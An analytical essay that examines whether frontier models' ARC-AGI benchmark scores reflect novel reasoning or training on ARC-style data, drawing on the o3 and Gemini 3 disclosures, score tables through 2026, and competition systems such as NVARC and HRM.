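# Do frontier models' ARC-AGI scores reflect novel reasoning or ARC-style training data?

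## How ARC-AGI works and how training data could raise a score

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle benchmarks for comparing AI systems' reasoning with people's. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation (the Foundation) in 2024. It now maintains the series, runs the official tests and holds a yearly competition. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of puzzles on coloured grids, while ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small games.

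The designers intend every puzzle to be new to the solver, so that a high score reflects reasoning about unfamiliar problems. By November 2026, the best commercial models solved about 98% of ARC-AGI-1 and 96% of ARC-AGI-2. But ten months earlier, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *ARC Prize 2025* that models were overfitting both benchmarks, meaning they did well partly because their training resembled the test. The researchers could not determine whether this was accidental or deliberate, or how much it raised scores.

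### What a solver sees

Each task starts with a few demonstration pairs, typically three. Each pair consists of an input grid and its correct output grid, and all the pairs follow the same unstated rule. The solver then gets a new input grid and must construct the output that the rule would produce, including working out the output grid's size. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values. One wrong cell makes the whole output wrong. The current rules allow two attempts at each test input, down from three in Chollet's original rules.

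In an invented puzzle on 3×3 grids, the first demonstration pair has an input that is black except for a green cell in the top left corner, and in the output the green cell is in the bottom left corner. The rule could be that the picture flips upside down or that coloured cells fall to the bottom. In the second pair, the input has a magenta cell at the top of the middle column and a green cell halfway down the right-hand column, and in the output both are on the bottom row. This rules out a flip, which would have left the green cell where it was. The test input has a blue cell at the top of the middle column and a magenta cell halfway down the left-hand column. Blue has not appeared before, but nothing in the examples ties the rule to particular colours, so the answer is two black rows above a row of magenta, blue and black.

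A person sees all this as a picture. A language model usually receives text, in which each grid is a list of rows and each cell a digit:

```
pair 1   input    [[3,0,0],[0,0,0],[0,0,0]]
         output   [[0,0,0],[0,0,0],[3,0,0]]
pair 2   input    [[0,6,0],[0,0,3],[0,0,0]]
         output   [[0,0,0],[0,0,0],[0,6,3]]
test     input    [[0,1,0],[6,0,0],[0,0,0]]
         answer   [[0,0,0],[0,0,0],[6,1,0]]
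```

When a grid is written as lists of digits, a column is the same position in successive lists, and "falling" is a relation between digits separated by other text. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, models get no tools by default on the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, so they cannot check a guess by writing and running a program.

By convention, each digit in an ARC grid stands for a colour, with 0 black, 1 blue, 2 red, 3 green, 4 yellow, 5 grey, 6 magenta, 7 orange, 8 cyan and 9 brown. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025), for example, includes the full list in a prompt. No puzzle depends on these colours, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* describes the choice as arbitrary. *ARCANA* (2026), another grid benchmark, uses white for 0, orange for 3 and red for 6. A model given only the digits therefore cannot deduce that 3 is green, which is why the Foundation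 took notice when Google's Gemini 3 used the customary colours unprompted.

### Why preparation spoils the measurement

Chollet (2019) made the case for unfamiliar puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued against inferring intelligence from skill at a task, because developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge by hand or supplying unlimited training data. At the extreme, a program could perform very well using only a lookup table with a dense enough sample of possible situations. It would return the answer stored for the nearest match, but it could not cope with situations the table did not cover.

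Chollet accordingly defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His formula averages over a range of tasks and over the possible courses of training for each, but at its heart is a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning, and generalization difficulty is roughly how far the test departs from what that learning covers. Practice on similar puzzles raises the score but lowers the ratio Chollet uses to define intelligence. It adds experience to the denominator, and it reduces the generalization difficulty in the numerator because the test is now closer to what the system has practiced. Two systems with the same score can therefore differ enormously in intelligence as Chollet defines it.

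Chollet also graded generalization by how new the situation is. An image classifier that recognizes new photographs of cats generalizes locally, within a kind of data it knows. A household robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalize broadly, and a system that could handle entirely new kinds of task would show extreme generalization. Separately from these grades, he defines developer-aware generalization as the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. The developer matters because a situation may be new to a system even though its developer prepared it for that situation. A lab that studied the public puzzles and trained a model on a million imitations would weaken the test in this way, even if the model never saw a hidden task.

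Every solver needs some prior knowledge, so Chollet also limited what the tasks may assume. They may assume only Core Knowledge, a term he took from developmental psychology for a few concepts that people have from birth or acquire very early. It covers objects that hold together and persist, agents that pursue goals, counting and simple arithmetic, and elementary geometry and topology, such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. The falling puzzle requires a solver to have some notion of a floor and to treat a coloured cell as an object that can move, but it does not require reading. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that a task in written English would put anyone who did not know the language at a disadvantage, whatever their reasoning ability.

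Chollet acknowledged that he had no measure of how much generalization the tasks demanded, and that a collection of about a thousand tasks, some overlapping in concept, might allow shortcuts.

### Public tasks and hidden tasks

To keep solvers from learning the answers in advance, the Foundation publishes some tasks and withholds others.

| Set | Tasks in ARC-AGI-1 | Tasks in ARC-AGI-2 | Who has access |
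|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Anyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Anyone |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | The Foundation; model providers receive the tasks during testing |
| Private | 100 | 120 | The Foundation and a few trusted parties |

These counts come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* and *ARC-AGI-2* pages. Sources disagree on the size of the ARC-AGI-2 training set. Chollet and colleagues put it at 400 tasks, all from ARC-AGI-1, and the paper that introduced ARC-AGI-2 gives no number. But ARC Prize's official ARC-AGI-2 repository contains 1,000 training tasks, a mix of old and new, and Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* page gives the same total. The figure of 400 looks like a mistake carried over from ARC-AGI-1.

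The competition uses the private set. Entrants submit a program that runs offline on the contest's own machines, so the tasks have no obvious way to leak. Commercial models run on their owners' servers, so the Foundation has to send the tasks there. It sends the semi-private set, requires the companies to agree to retain no data, and admits that some leakage is possible over time. A verified score is one that the Foundation has measured itself on hidden tasks, which for a commercial model are the semi-private ones.

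Scores on a private test set can reveal information about its tasks even if the tasks are never released. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that the organisers of four competitions returned some 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Each score gave entrants a little information about which methods worked on those tasks, which they could use to tune their programs.

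That was one reason to replace the benchmark, and its vulnerability to brute-force search was another. The best entry of 2020 solved 20% of the private tasks, but that year's entries together solved 49%, mostly by trying vast numbers of candidate programs until one fitted the examples. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers kept the format but made the rules more complex. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only a single transformation. In ARC-AGI-2, several rules may apply at once, each step may depend on the result of the last, a detail of the grid may determine which rule applies, or a shape may serve as a symbol whose meaning the solver must infer from the examples. The falling puzzle would be more like an ARC-AGI-2 task if cells fell only when the top left corner was blue and rose otherwise, and if each cell took on the colour of whatever it landed on. The solver would then have to move the cells in the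 right order.

At least two members of the public solved each task in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets, and participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes per task. The AI systems of the time could solve few of them. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and the winning program of the 2024 competition fell from 56% to 2.5%. Since the two benchmarks share a format, whatever these systems knew about the format helped very little by itself once the rules became harder.

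The designers also sorted tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets. This makes scores comparable across the sets. As a side effect, it also makes the public tasks an excellent guide to the hidden ones.

### Three routes to contamination

Contamination here means any rise in a score that comes from training on the test's items, its format or close imitations of its tasks. It need not involve cheating, because the Foundation publishes its training tasks so that developers can train on them.

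Training data can raise a score most simply through a leak, in which the data includes test tasks and their answers. If the leaked tasks are public, the model will score higher on the public set than on the hidden set. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize expects the two scores to differ by less than one point if the model hasn't overfitted, and its testing policy accepts an outside submission only if the scores are within three points of each other. For ARC-AGI-1, whose public tasks are easier, the policy allows a difference of up to ten points.

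This check fails if the hidden tasks leak as well, because the gap then closes again. The policy therefore lists a narrowing gap as a possible sign of exposure. A small gap could mean that the model memorised none of the tasks or all of them. The gap also can't be large when a model scores 96% on the hidden set, because the maximum score is only four points higher. Freshly written tasks, or a run on the private set, would be better evidence at that level.

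A model may also have learned to treat a nested list of digits as an ARC puzzle, to read 0 as background, and to try rules that involve moving, recolouring, filling or counting. It then skips the part of the problem that consists of working out what kind of problem it is. This can be tested by keeping the rule and changing the symbols, for instance by writing the falling puzzle with q for black and m for green. The relations between the cells stay the same, so a solver that works only from the demonstration pairs should do just as well. A lower score suggests reliance on the familiar notation, though part of the drop could arise because the new text is harder for a model to process.

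Dense practice is harder to detect. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a training loop in which a model generates ARC-style puzzles and solves them, the solutions are checked automatically, and the model is trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The loop can be repeated to produce up to millions of tasks. With enough of them, most hidden tasks will closely resemble something the model has practised. The model then works like Chollet's lookup table, except that it can adapt a near match, while the table could only return it. Changing the symbols may not reveal this practice, because a developer can also shuffle the colours during training. Two other tests are more informative. One is to change the kind of task while assuming no more than Core Knowledge, so that the practised routines no longer fit. The other is to compare the model with one that never trained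 on such tasks. Both have limits, because a new kind of task may be harder for reasons unrelated to practice, and the comparison requires knowledge of the training data.

Hiding test tasks keeps their answers out of the training data, but the public tasks still show models the format and the kinds of rules to expect. When ARC Prize announced its verification scheme in November 2025, it still presented testing on unseen tasks as assurance that models were reasoning rather than recalling examples. By April 2026, it thought future private sets must differ in kind from anything its designers publish. The later view is better because ARC-AGI-2's public and private sets are so similar.

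But a correct answer can draw on both practice and reasoning, so it would be a mistake to sort answers into one or the other. Suppose three models all solve the falling puzzle. The first was trained on hundreds of puzzles with falling cells, so it can recognise the rule rather than work it out. The second was trained on puzzles where cells slide sideways and has to adapt that rule. The third was trained on text about gravity but no grid puzzles, and has to connect the two without having seen an example. All three get the same score, and many intermediate cases are possible. Even the first model has to choose the right rule from the many it has learned and apply it without error to a new grid.

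A given number of practice puzzles also covers a smaller share of the possible rule sequences as those sequences get longer. Suppose, for illustration, that all puzzles draw on 100 elementary rules. Counting repeats, there are a million ways to apply three rules in sequence and 100 million ways to apply four. A million well-chosen practice puzzles could include every sequence of three but only 1% of the sequences of four, so the same model might recall the rule for one hidden task and work out the rule for the next.

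## What model outputs and laboratory disclosures reveal

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, which works through long chains of reasoning before it answers. A preview version scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI's GPT-4o had reached 5% that year. For the 75.7% score, o3 produced six independent solutions (samples) per task and apparently submitted the most frequent ones. With 1,024 samples per task, which took 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%.

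Both runs cost more per task than the roughly $5 the Foundation had paid people. At later list prices, they cost about $26 and $4,560 per task, and Chollet and colleagues give much higher estimates of $200 and $20,000.

### The argument over o3

The Foundation also reported in its post that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set (300 of its 400 tasks) and had shared no further details. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* objected that OpenAI had trained the model on the test when it should have tested whether o3 could start from scratch. Melanie Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) was more measured. Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who now sits on the panel that reviews the Foundation's testing methods, had valued ARC because solving it was supposed to require hardly any training on such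 puzzles. She wondered whether o3 could have done as well without that training.

OpenAI played down o3's training on ARC tasks. Chief executive Sam Altman said at the launch that the company had not done specific work on the benchmark, although part of his remark is inaudible and the rest includes the words "we target". An employee later wrote that ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that OpenAI had done no extra fine-tuning on them at the end.

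A tiny fraction can still matter, depending on how a developer uses it. A model that only reads 300 puzzles with their answers may see each one a few times. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to a correct answer, so 300 puzzles could supply many thousands of rounds of practice. OpenAI does not specify in its statements which of the two happened.

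Chollet defended the result, replying that the public training set was meant for training and that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not added synthetic tasks. He called o3 a genuine breakthrough and said it could adapt to tasks it had not seen before.

The rules support Chollet's position, and "cheated" is too strong, because the score came from tasks other than those 300. Several results also suggest that practice on the 300 tasks explains only part of the score. Programs in the 2024 competition trained on greatly expanded versions of the same tasks and reached only about 55% on the private set. The same trained o3 model improved from 75.7% to 87.5% by using more computation. On the public evaluation tasks, it scored 82.8% and 91.5% at the two computation settings, 7 and 4 points above its results on hidden tasks. Both gaps are within the ten points that the Foundation now tolerates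 for ARC-AGI-1. Even at the higher setting, o3 failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that people find straightforward, so it had evidently not memorised all the answers.

Nobody knows how o3 would have scored without ARC training. The Foundation wrote in December 2024 that it had not yet tested such a version. It was still correcting the post's prices a year later but did not change that statement.

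The nearest substitute is the o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025. OpenAI told the Foundation that it had not directly trained this model on ARC-AGI, though ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) considers some indirect exposure likely because the tasks are public. The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its medium setting, and 41% and 1.9% at its low setting. At its high setting, it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The Foundation kept that run off its leaderboard because answers to the easier tasks tended to come back first.

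The drop from 76% to 53% does not isolate the effect of ARC training, because OpenAI also changed the underlying model, reduced the compute available to it, added image input and tuned it for chat. Any of these changes could have affected the score. ARC data could also have contributed more than 23 points. If the released model's training data included some ARC material from the web, a model with no exposure at all might have scored below 53%.

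### The colours in Gemini 3's reasoning

A year after o3's developer disclosed evidence about its training data, evidence about Google's Gemini 3 came from the model's own output. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons at greater length, the Foundation found the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The prompt had not mentioned ARC or colours, yet both number-colour pairs match ARC's mapping. ARC Prize (2025) took this as a strong sign that ARC data was represented in the model well enough for Gemini to recognise the puzzles from nested lists of digits alone.

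Exposure to ARC data is by far the best explanation. A model that assigned ARC's ten colours to the ten digits at random would get both 3 and 6 right once in 90 tries. This figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the Foundation picked one line from a great deal of output and did not report how often Gemini names colours or how often it names the right ones, but coincidence is still hard to believe.

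It is less clear what ARC-related material Gemini was trained on. ARC's task files contain digits and no colour names. The names appear in related material, such as the software that displays the tasks, research papers, prompts that list the colours, and solutions that people or models have written out in words. ARC had been public for six years by then, so if Gemini was trained on a large part of the web, its training data probably included this material whether or not Google was targeting the benchmark. A model might name the colours correctly after training on either a few hundred discussions of ARC or a million imitation tasks.

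The line also doesn't show how many points Gemini gained from the exposure. A solver who knows that 6 means magenta still has to work out what magenta squares do in a new puzzle. Recognising the format may help indirectly, by bringing to mind the kinds of rules ARC uses. To measure that effect, the Foundation would have had to give Gemini the same puzzles with the format disguised, and it reported no such test.

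The length of a model's reasoning is similarly ambiguous. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or piece of a word), while Deep Think used 138,000 on the same task. The shorter solution could indicate recall or an easy puzzle. The Foundation cites these figures for a different purpose, to show that the longer modes keep reasoning even when a task doesn't require it.

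The Foundation based its claim of overfitting on the colour evidence and on the similarity between its public and hidden tasks, but it could not determine the overfitting's cause or size. The claim is narrower than the word suggests, because an overfitted model usually memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, whereas these models succeed on new ones. Chollet and colleagues grant that reasoning models have some real ability to adapt to tasks a certain distance from what they know. They argue that this ability lets a model exploit a hidden set that merely resembles its training data.

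### A loop that would produce dense practice

By April 2026, the Foundation had a more definite account of how models could have had so much practice. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop of self-generated puzzles, which it calls a simple strategy. For the falling puzzle, a model might write a short program that makes coloured cells drop to the bottom of a grid. It would run the program on random grids to produce some demonstration pairs and a test input, and set the test output aside. A solver would attempt the puzzle many times, and software would compare each answer with the stored output, cell by cell, and discard the failures. The reasoning behind the successes would become training data, and the improved model would start on the next batch.

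ARC's format suits such a loop because software can check an answer exactly. The LessWrong post about o3 had argued that ordinary training data could not teach a model to solve ARC puzzles, since hardly anyone writes out how they solve visual puzzles. The loop gets around this shortage because the model writes the reasoning itself.

The Foundation believes that frontier models have had dense training of this kind, but it does not report observing it at any laboratory. In December 2025 it said it believed overfitting was happening, and in April 2026 it said more firmly that it believed overfitting had happened, but it cited the same line from Gemini 3 as evidence both times. The method is practical, since competition teams have trained on synthetic tasks in bulk. A laboratory could also train this way without aiming at ARC. A company that generates many kinds of checkable puzzles to improve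 general reasoning might well include coloured grids, which would give its models dense practice for ARC.

### From 37.6% to 95.8%

ARC-AGI-2 scores kept rising after the Foundation's warning. In the table below, the 2025 figures come from ARC Prize's *Which AI Reasoning Model Is Best?* and its year-end analysis, and the 2026 figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
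|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | — | 8.6% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | — | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | OpenAI | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | xAI | 90.2% | 61.4% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 98.5% | 93.8% |
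| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Most of the rise happened in about half a year, from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5. Since then the leaders have had little room to improve. Each ARC-AGI-2 task is worth 0.8 points, so GPT-6.2 is ahead of GPT-6 by about one task. The Foundation runs each test once instead of averaging several runs. On ARC-AGI-1, ten of the models the Foundation listed between June and November 2026 scored 98.5%.

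Better reasoning and more practice on grids would each produce a steep curve like this one. xAI may likewise trail the other three labs because Grok reasons less well or because it has had less practice on grids. Grok's ARC-AGI-2 score fell from 67.1% in August (Grok 4.6) to 61.4% in September (Grok 4.7), while its ARC-AGI-1 score rose by almost three points.

A comparison of scores on public and hidden tasks is slightly more informative. It is possible for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 because ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the model's result on every public task. At its maximum setting, the model solved 114 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, or 95.0%, and scored 90.4% on the semi-private set. The 4.6-point difference exceeds the three points that the Foundation would accept from an outside entrant. Familiarity with the public tasks would explain it, but so would chance. With 120 tasks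 in each set, a difference of about three points either way is ordinary sampling error, and at the next setting down the difference was only 2.5 points. Memorised public answers would not affect the verified scores in the table.

The hidden tasks have been sent to many servers. The Foundation's table has 38 entries from 14 developers in less than six months, several of them for models tested at more than one effort level. Besides no-retention agreements, the Foundation's main safeguard is releasing a new benchmark about once a year.

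### How the laboratories present their scores

The Foundation runs its own tests under consistent conditions. It normally tests models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without tools or a harness (software that would let them act as agents). It calculates costs from retail prices and limits each run to $10,000. These conditions matter because a model's score can change a great deal without any change to its training. Poetiq, a harness developer, built one that has Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its solutions. This raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. The Foundation lists such results in a separate category.

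However, ARC Prize's testing policy does not require developers to state how much ARC-style data they trained on. Its closest safeguard is a rule that commercial providers must earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that companies with many paying customers are under pressure to build models that generalise. This protection seems weak because, if ARC tasks were as small a part of o3's training as OpenAI said, a company can add puzzles to its training data without neglecting what its customers want.

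OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI reported ARC-AGI scores in 2025. Chollet and colleagues say, loosely, that they did so on model cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model. Longterm Wiki's copy of the Foundation's analysis, *ARC Prize 2024-2025 results*, links to videos for OpenAI and xAI, a launch post for Anthropic, and a model page for Google that marks the score "ARC Prize Verified".

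OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Both figures match the Foundation's, but the results table does not label them as verified. According to a general note, OpenAI ran its evaluations of GPT models in its own research environment or through its public interface. The label is useful because laboratories' own figures may rest on different tasks or prompts, as ARC Prize warned when it introduced verification. The post reports each score at the best-performing effort level and gives the model's price per token, but not the cost of the ARC runs.

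OpenAI disclosed more about the harness for ARC-AGI-3, where the choice of harness moved the score from 62.7% to 99.9%. In a footnote, it mentions two changed settings and says they do not specifically target the benchmark. Neither the main text nor the results tables contain anything like the training-data figure OpenAI gave for o3, and neither do the Foundation's result pages for the 2026 models.

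Anthropic, too, had not explained its model's gain when Opus 5 set a record on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The Decoder considered targeted training plausible because Anthropic developed the model after the new format became public, but it had no evidence that Anthropic had trained on the actual tasks.

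## What systems with known training data can score

Laboratories don't publish their models' training data, but many independent researchers describe how they built their systems and release the code. Their results show how high a system can score with a given kind of training. The clearest evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch, because a system built on an existing language model is also influenced by any ARC material in that model's training data.

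### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

In June 2024, the best program on ARC-AGI-1's private set scored 34%. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought existing language models could do better if they wrote programs instead of grids. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes his six days of work on the idea.

GPT-4o received each puzzle as images and text, together with handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning, and wrote about 5,000 Python programs that might implement the rule. For the falling puzzle, a correct program would move the coloured cells in each column to the bottom. Software ran every program on the demonstration inputs and compared the results with the demonstration outputs. Greenblatt then picked the 12 most promising programs, showed GPT-4o their outputs, and had it write about 3,000 revisions. He submitted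 the most common answers from the programs that reproduced every demonstration pair.

The method solved 50% of 100 sampled public evaluation tasks with three attempts per task, and 48% with two. Without the revisions, it solved 37%. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, so Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70% would take about two million programs per task.

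A commenter pointed out that GPT-4o's training data included the public task files. The Foundation then tested Greenblatt's method on hidden tasks, where it took first place among systems built on commercial models. ARC Prize reports a score of 43%, with 2,048 programs per task. Greenblatt estimated that cutting the number of programs from 8,000 to 2,048 should lower the score by about six points, so the move to hidden tasks seems to have lowered it little or not at all. The previous record holder had dropped from 52% on public tasks to 34% on private ones. Memorised answers therefore explain little of Greenblatt's score, although GPT-4o may still have benefited from knowing the format.

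Chollet had said on a podcast that language models are frozen after training and do not really put together new programs for each new task. Greenblatt replied that three claims could not all be true: that scoring 50% requires some learning on each puzzle, that choosing among some 6,000 programs is not learning, and that language models never learn while answering. He rejected the third because 6,000 random Python programs would never include the right one, so GPT-4o must have learned something from the demonstration pairs.

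Chollet answered that generating many programs, running them and keeping the ones that work is program search. The number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length, and a language model helps by suggesting where to look. On this view, Greenblatt had shown that language models and search work well together, which Chollet already believed.

They disagreed mainly about how to describe what happened. Choosing one program out of 8,000 supplies about 13 bits of information, the equivalent of 13 yes-or-no answers, while even a short Python program takes hundreds of bits to specify. GPT-4o must therefore have done most of the narrowing. It could have inferred the rule from the examples, or tried transformations it knew from earlier puzzles and code. Greenblatt conceded that his argument might fail if much of the score came from contamination, which he thought very unlikely.

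Another commenter suggested testing whether ARC requires combining a model with search by giving a language model the puzzles as prompts and asking it to return finished grids. The leading commercial models have since passed this test without tools.

Program search also improved as the models did. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists two later systems. Jeremy Berman's system, which used Grok 4 to write and revise rules in English, reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. E. Pang's system, which built up a library of reusable Python code, reached 77.1% and 26.0%. Grok 4 may reason better than GPT-4o or may have had more training on grid puzzles, but neither model's training data is public.

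### Practice before the test and during it

Entrants in the Foundation's offline competition cannot call commercial models. The ARC-AGI-2 contest allows their programs 12 hours on four modest graphics processors for 240 tasks, or three minutes per task. Entrants therefore have to do much of the work beforehand.

The 2025 winners, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of the chipmaker NVIDIA, competed as NVARC. They started from a version of the open-weight language model Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They then used larger open models to break puzzles into concepts and write new puzzles. NVARC's repository contains 103,000 synthetic tasks made this way and 3.2 million altered puzzles.

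Altered copies are easy to make because a puzzle stays valid if every grid gets the same rotation, reflection or swap of colours. A quarter turn changes the falling puzzle into one where cells slide sideways. A puzzle that uses all ten colours has about 2.9 million versions, counting the eight rotations and reflections combined with every reshuffling of the colours other than black. Training on such copies discourages a model from tying a rule to one colour or direction.

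The team fine-tunes its model on all this before the contest. Test-time training starts once the program receives a hidden puzzle. If the puzzle has three demonstration pairs, the program can treat one as a question and the other two as examples, then rotate the roles. That gives three practice puzzles with known answers, and altering them gives many more. The program uses these to adjust the model's weights before attempting the real test input. It may also answer several altered versions of that input, undo the alterations in its answers, and submit the grid that comes up most often.

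*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* reports that test-time training gave up to six times the accuracy of models that had only the earlier fine-tuning. It also found that the earlier fine-tuning was still crucial, along with the altered copies and the training on each puzzle. Test-time training therefore multiplies what a model gained from practice on similar tasks but has not replaced that practice.

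NVIDIA said its team moved the complex reasoning into the production of synthetic tasks because heavy reasoning methods would not fit into the contest's time limit. The final models were trained heavily on those tasks and, by its account, only had to recognise and adapt patterns.

### From 2.5% to 91%

A team called the ARChitects won the 2024 competition with 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1's private set, using test-time training. Their program scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet and colleagues generally treat anything below 5% as noise. NVARC built on that program, with a different base model, the synthetic tasks and a second kind of network, and reached 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 at $0.20 per task. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, after replacing their model with one designed for two-dimensional grids.

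The Foundation released the next year's results on 4 December 2026, and the scores were much higher. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, the threshold for the Grand Prize. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also gives that score.

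| Year | System | Score | Set | Reported preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The ARChitects | 53.5% | ARC-AGI-1, private | Fine-tuning, altered copies, test-time training |
| 2025 | NVARC | 24.03% | ARC-AGI-2, private | The same, plus 103,000 synthetic tasks |
| 2026 | Fields Model | 91.25% | ARC-AGI-2, private | Not given in the news coverage |
| 2026 | Frieder's agents | 87.22% | ARC-AGI-2, public leaderboard | Large general model, reinforcement learning |

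Neither news report describes the winners' training data. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, a description that fits almost any successful entry since 2024. Winners must release their solutions to collect the prize money, so it should eventually be possible to find out what they trained on.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one highly ranked entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard that ranks entries on the semi-private set during the contest. The entry used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general language model with 176 billion parameters, heavily compressed to fit the contest's hardware. Several agents work on each puzzle independently, writing and testing programs, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. The system also records the agents' work so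 it can be used as training data, and one of the submissions used weights trained by reinforcement learning.

This is broadly Greenblatt's method, but with a model that writes much better code and with far fewer blind guesses. It also has the same problem, because anyone can download Qwen's weights, but they don't reveal what the model was originally trained on. If Qwen's developers trained it on millions of coloured grids, Frieder's agents benefited from that training.

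### Networks that start from nothing

Networks trained from scratch avoid this difficulty. In June 2025, Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million parameters. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 tasks. It credited the model's brain-inspired design, in which a slow planning module and a fast working module take turns.

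That August, the Foundation measured HRM on hidden tasks and then changed its components one after another. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports verified scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. HRM's two-module design mattered little, since an ordinary transformer, the standard architecture of language models, came within about five points when it replaced the modules. A loop that feeds the network's answer back to it for correction contributed more. A single round of correction added 13 points, and eight passes doubled the score of one. Most of that benefit came from using the loop in training. On a single pass, a network trained with the loop scored over 15 points higher than one trained without it.

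The experiment most relevant to contamination changed which puzzles HRM trained on. HRM had originally trained on altered copies of the demonstration pairs from 960 tasks: 400 public training tasks, 160 tasks from a related benchmark called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks on which it would be scored. The Foundation removed the first two groups and trained HRM only on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs. HRM still scored 31%, about three quarters of its original score, so the other 560 tasks had contributed ten points.

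Unusually, HRM sees those demonstration pairs only in training, not when it answers. It receives the test input and a code identifying the puzzle, and must already have learned which rule the code stands for, so it cannot attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training. ARC Prize calls this memorising solutions to specific tasks. That is a little harsh, because the training never includes the test outputs. The network has to extract a rule from the same few examples that every solver gets and apply it to a new grid.

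Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) kept HRM's loop of repeated correction but dropped its two modules. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, which is consistent with the finding that HRM owed little to its hierarchy. Chollet and colleagues also place TRM among the methods whose task-specific training all happens at test time. However, the split into 31 points and ten was measured only for HRM. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined the same question for TRM because its original paper had left open how much came from the architecture, test-time computation or task-specific knowledge.

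Even the loop may be unnecessary. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on the public puzzles, with the test answers withheld. The model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

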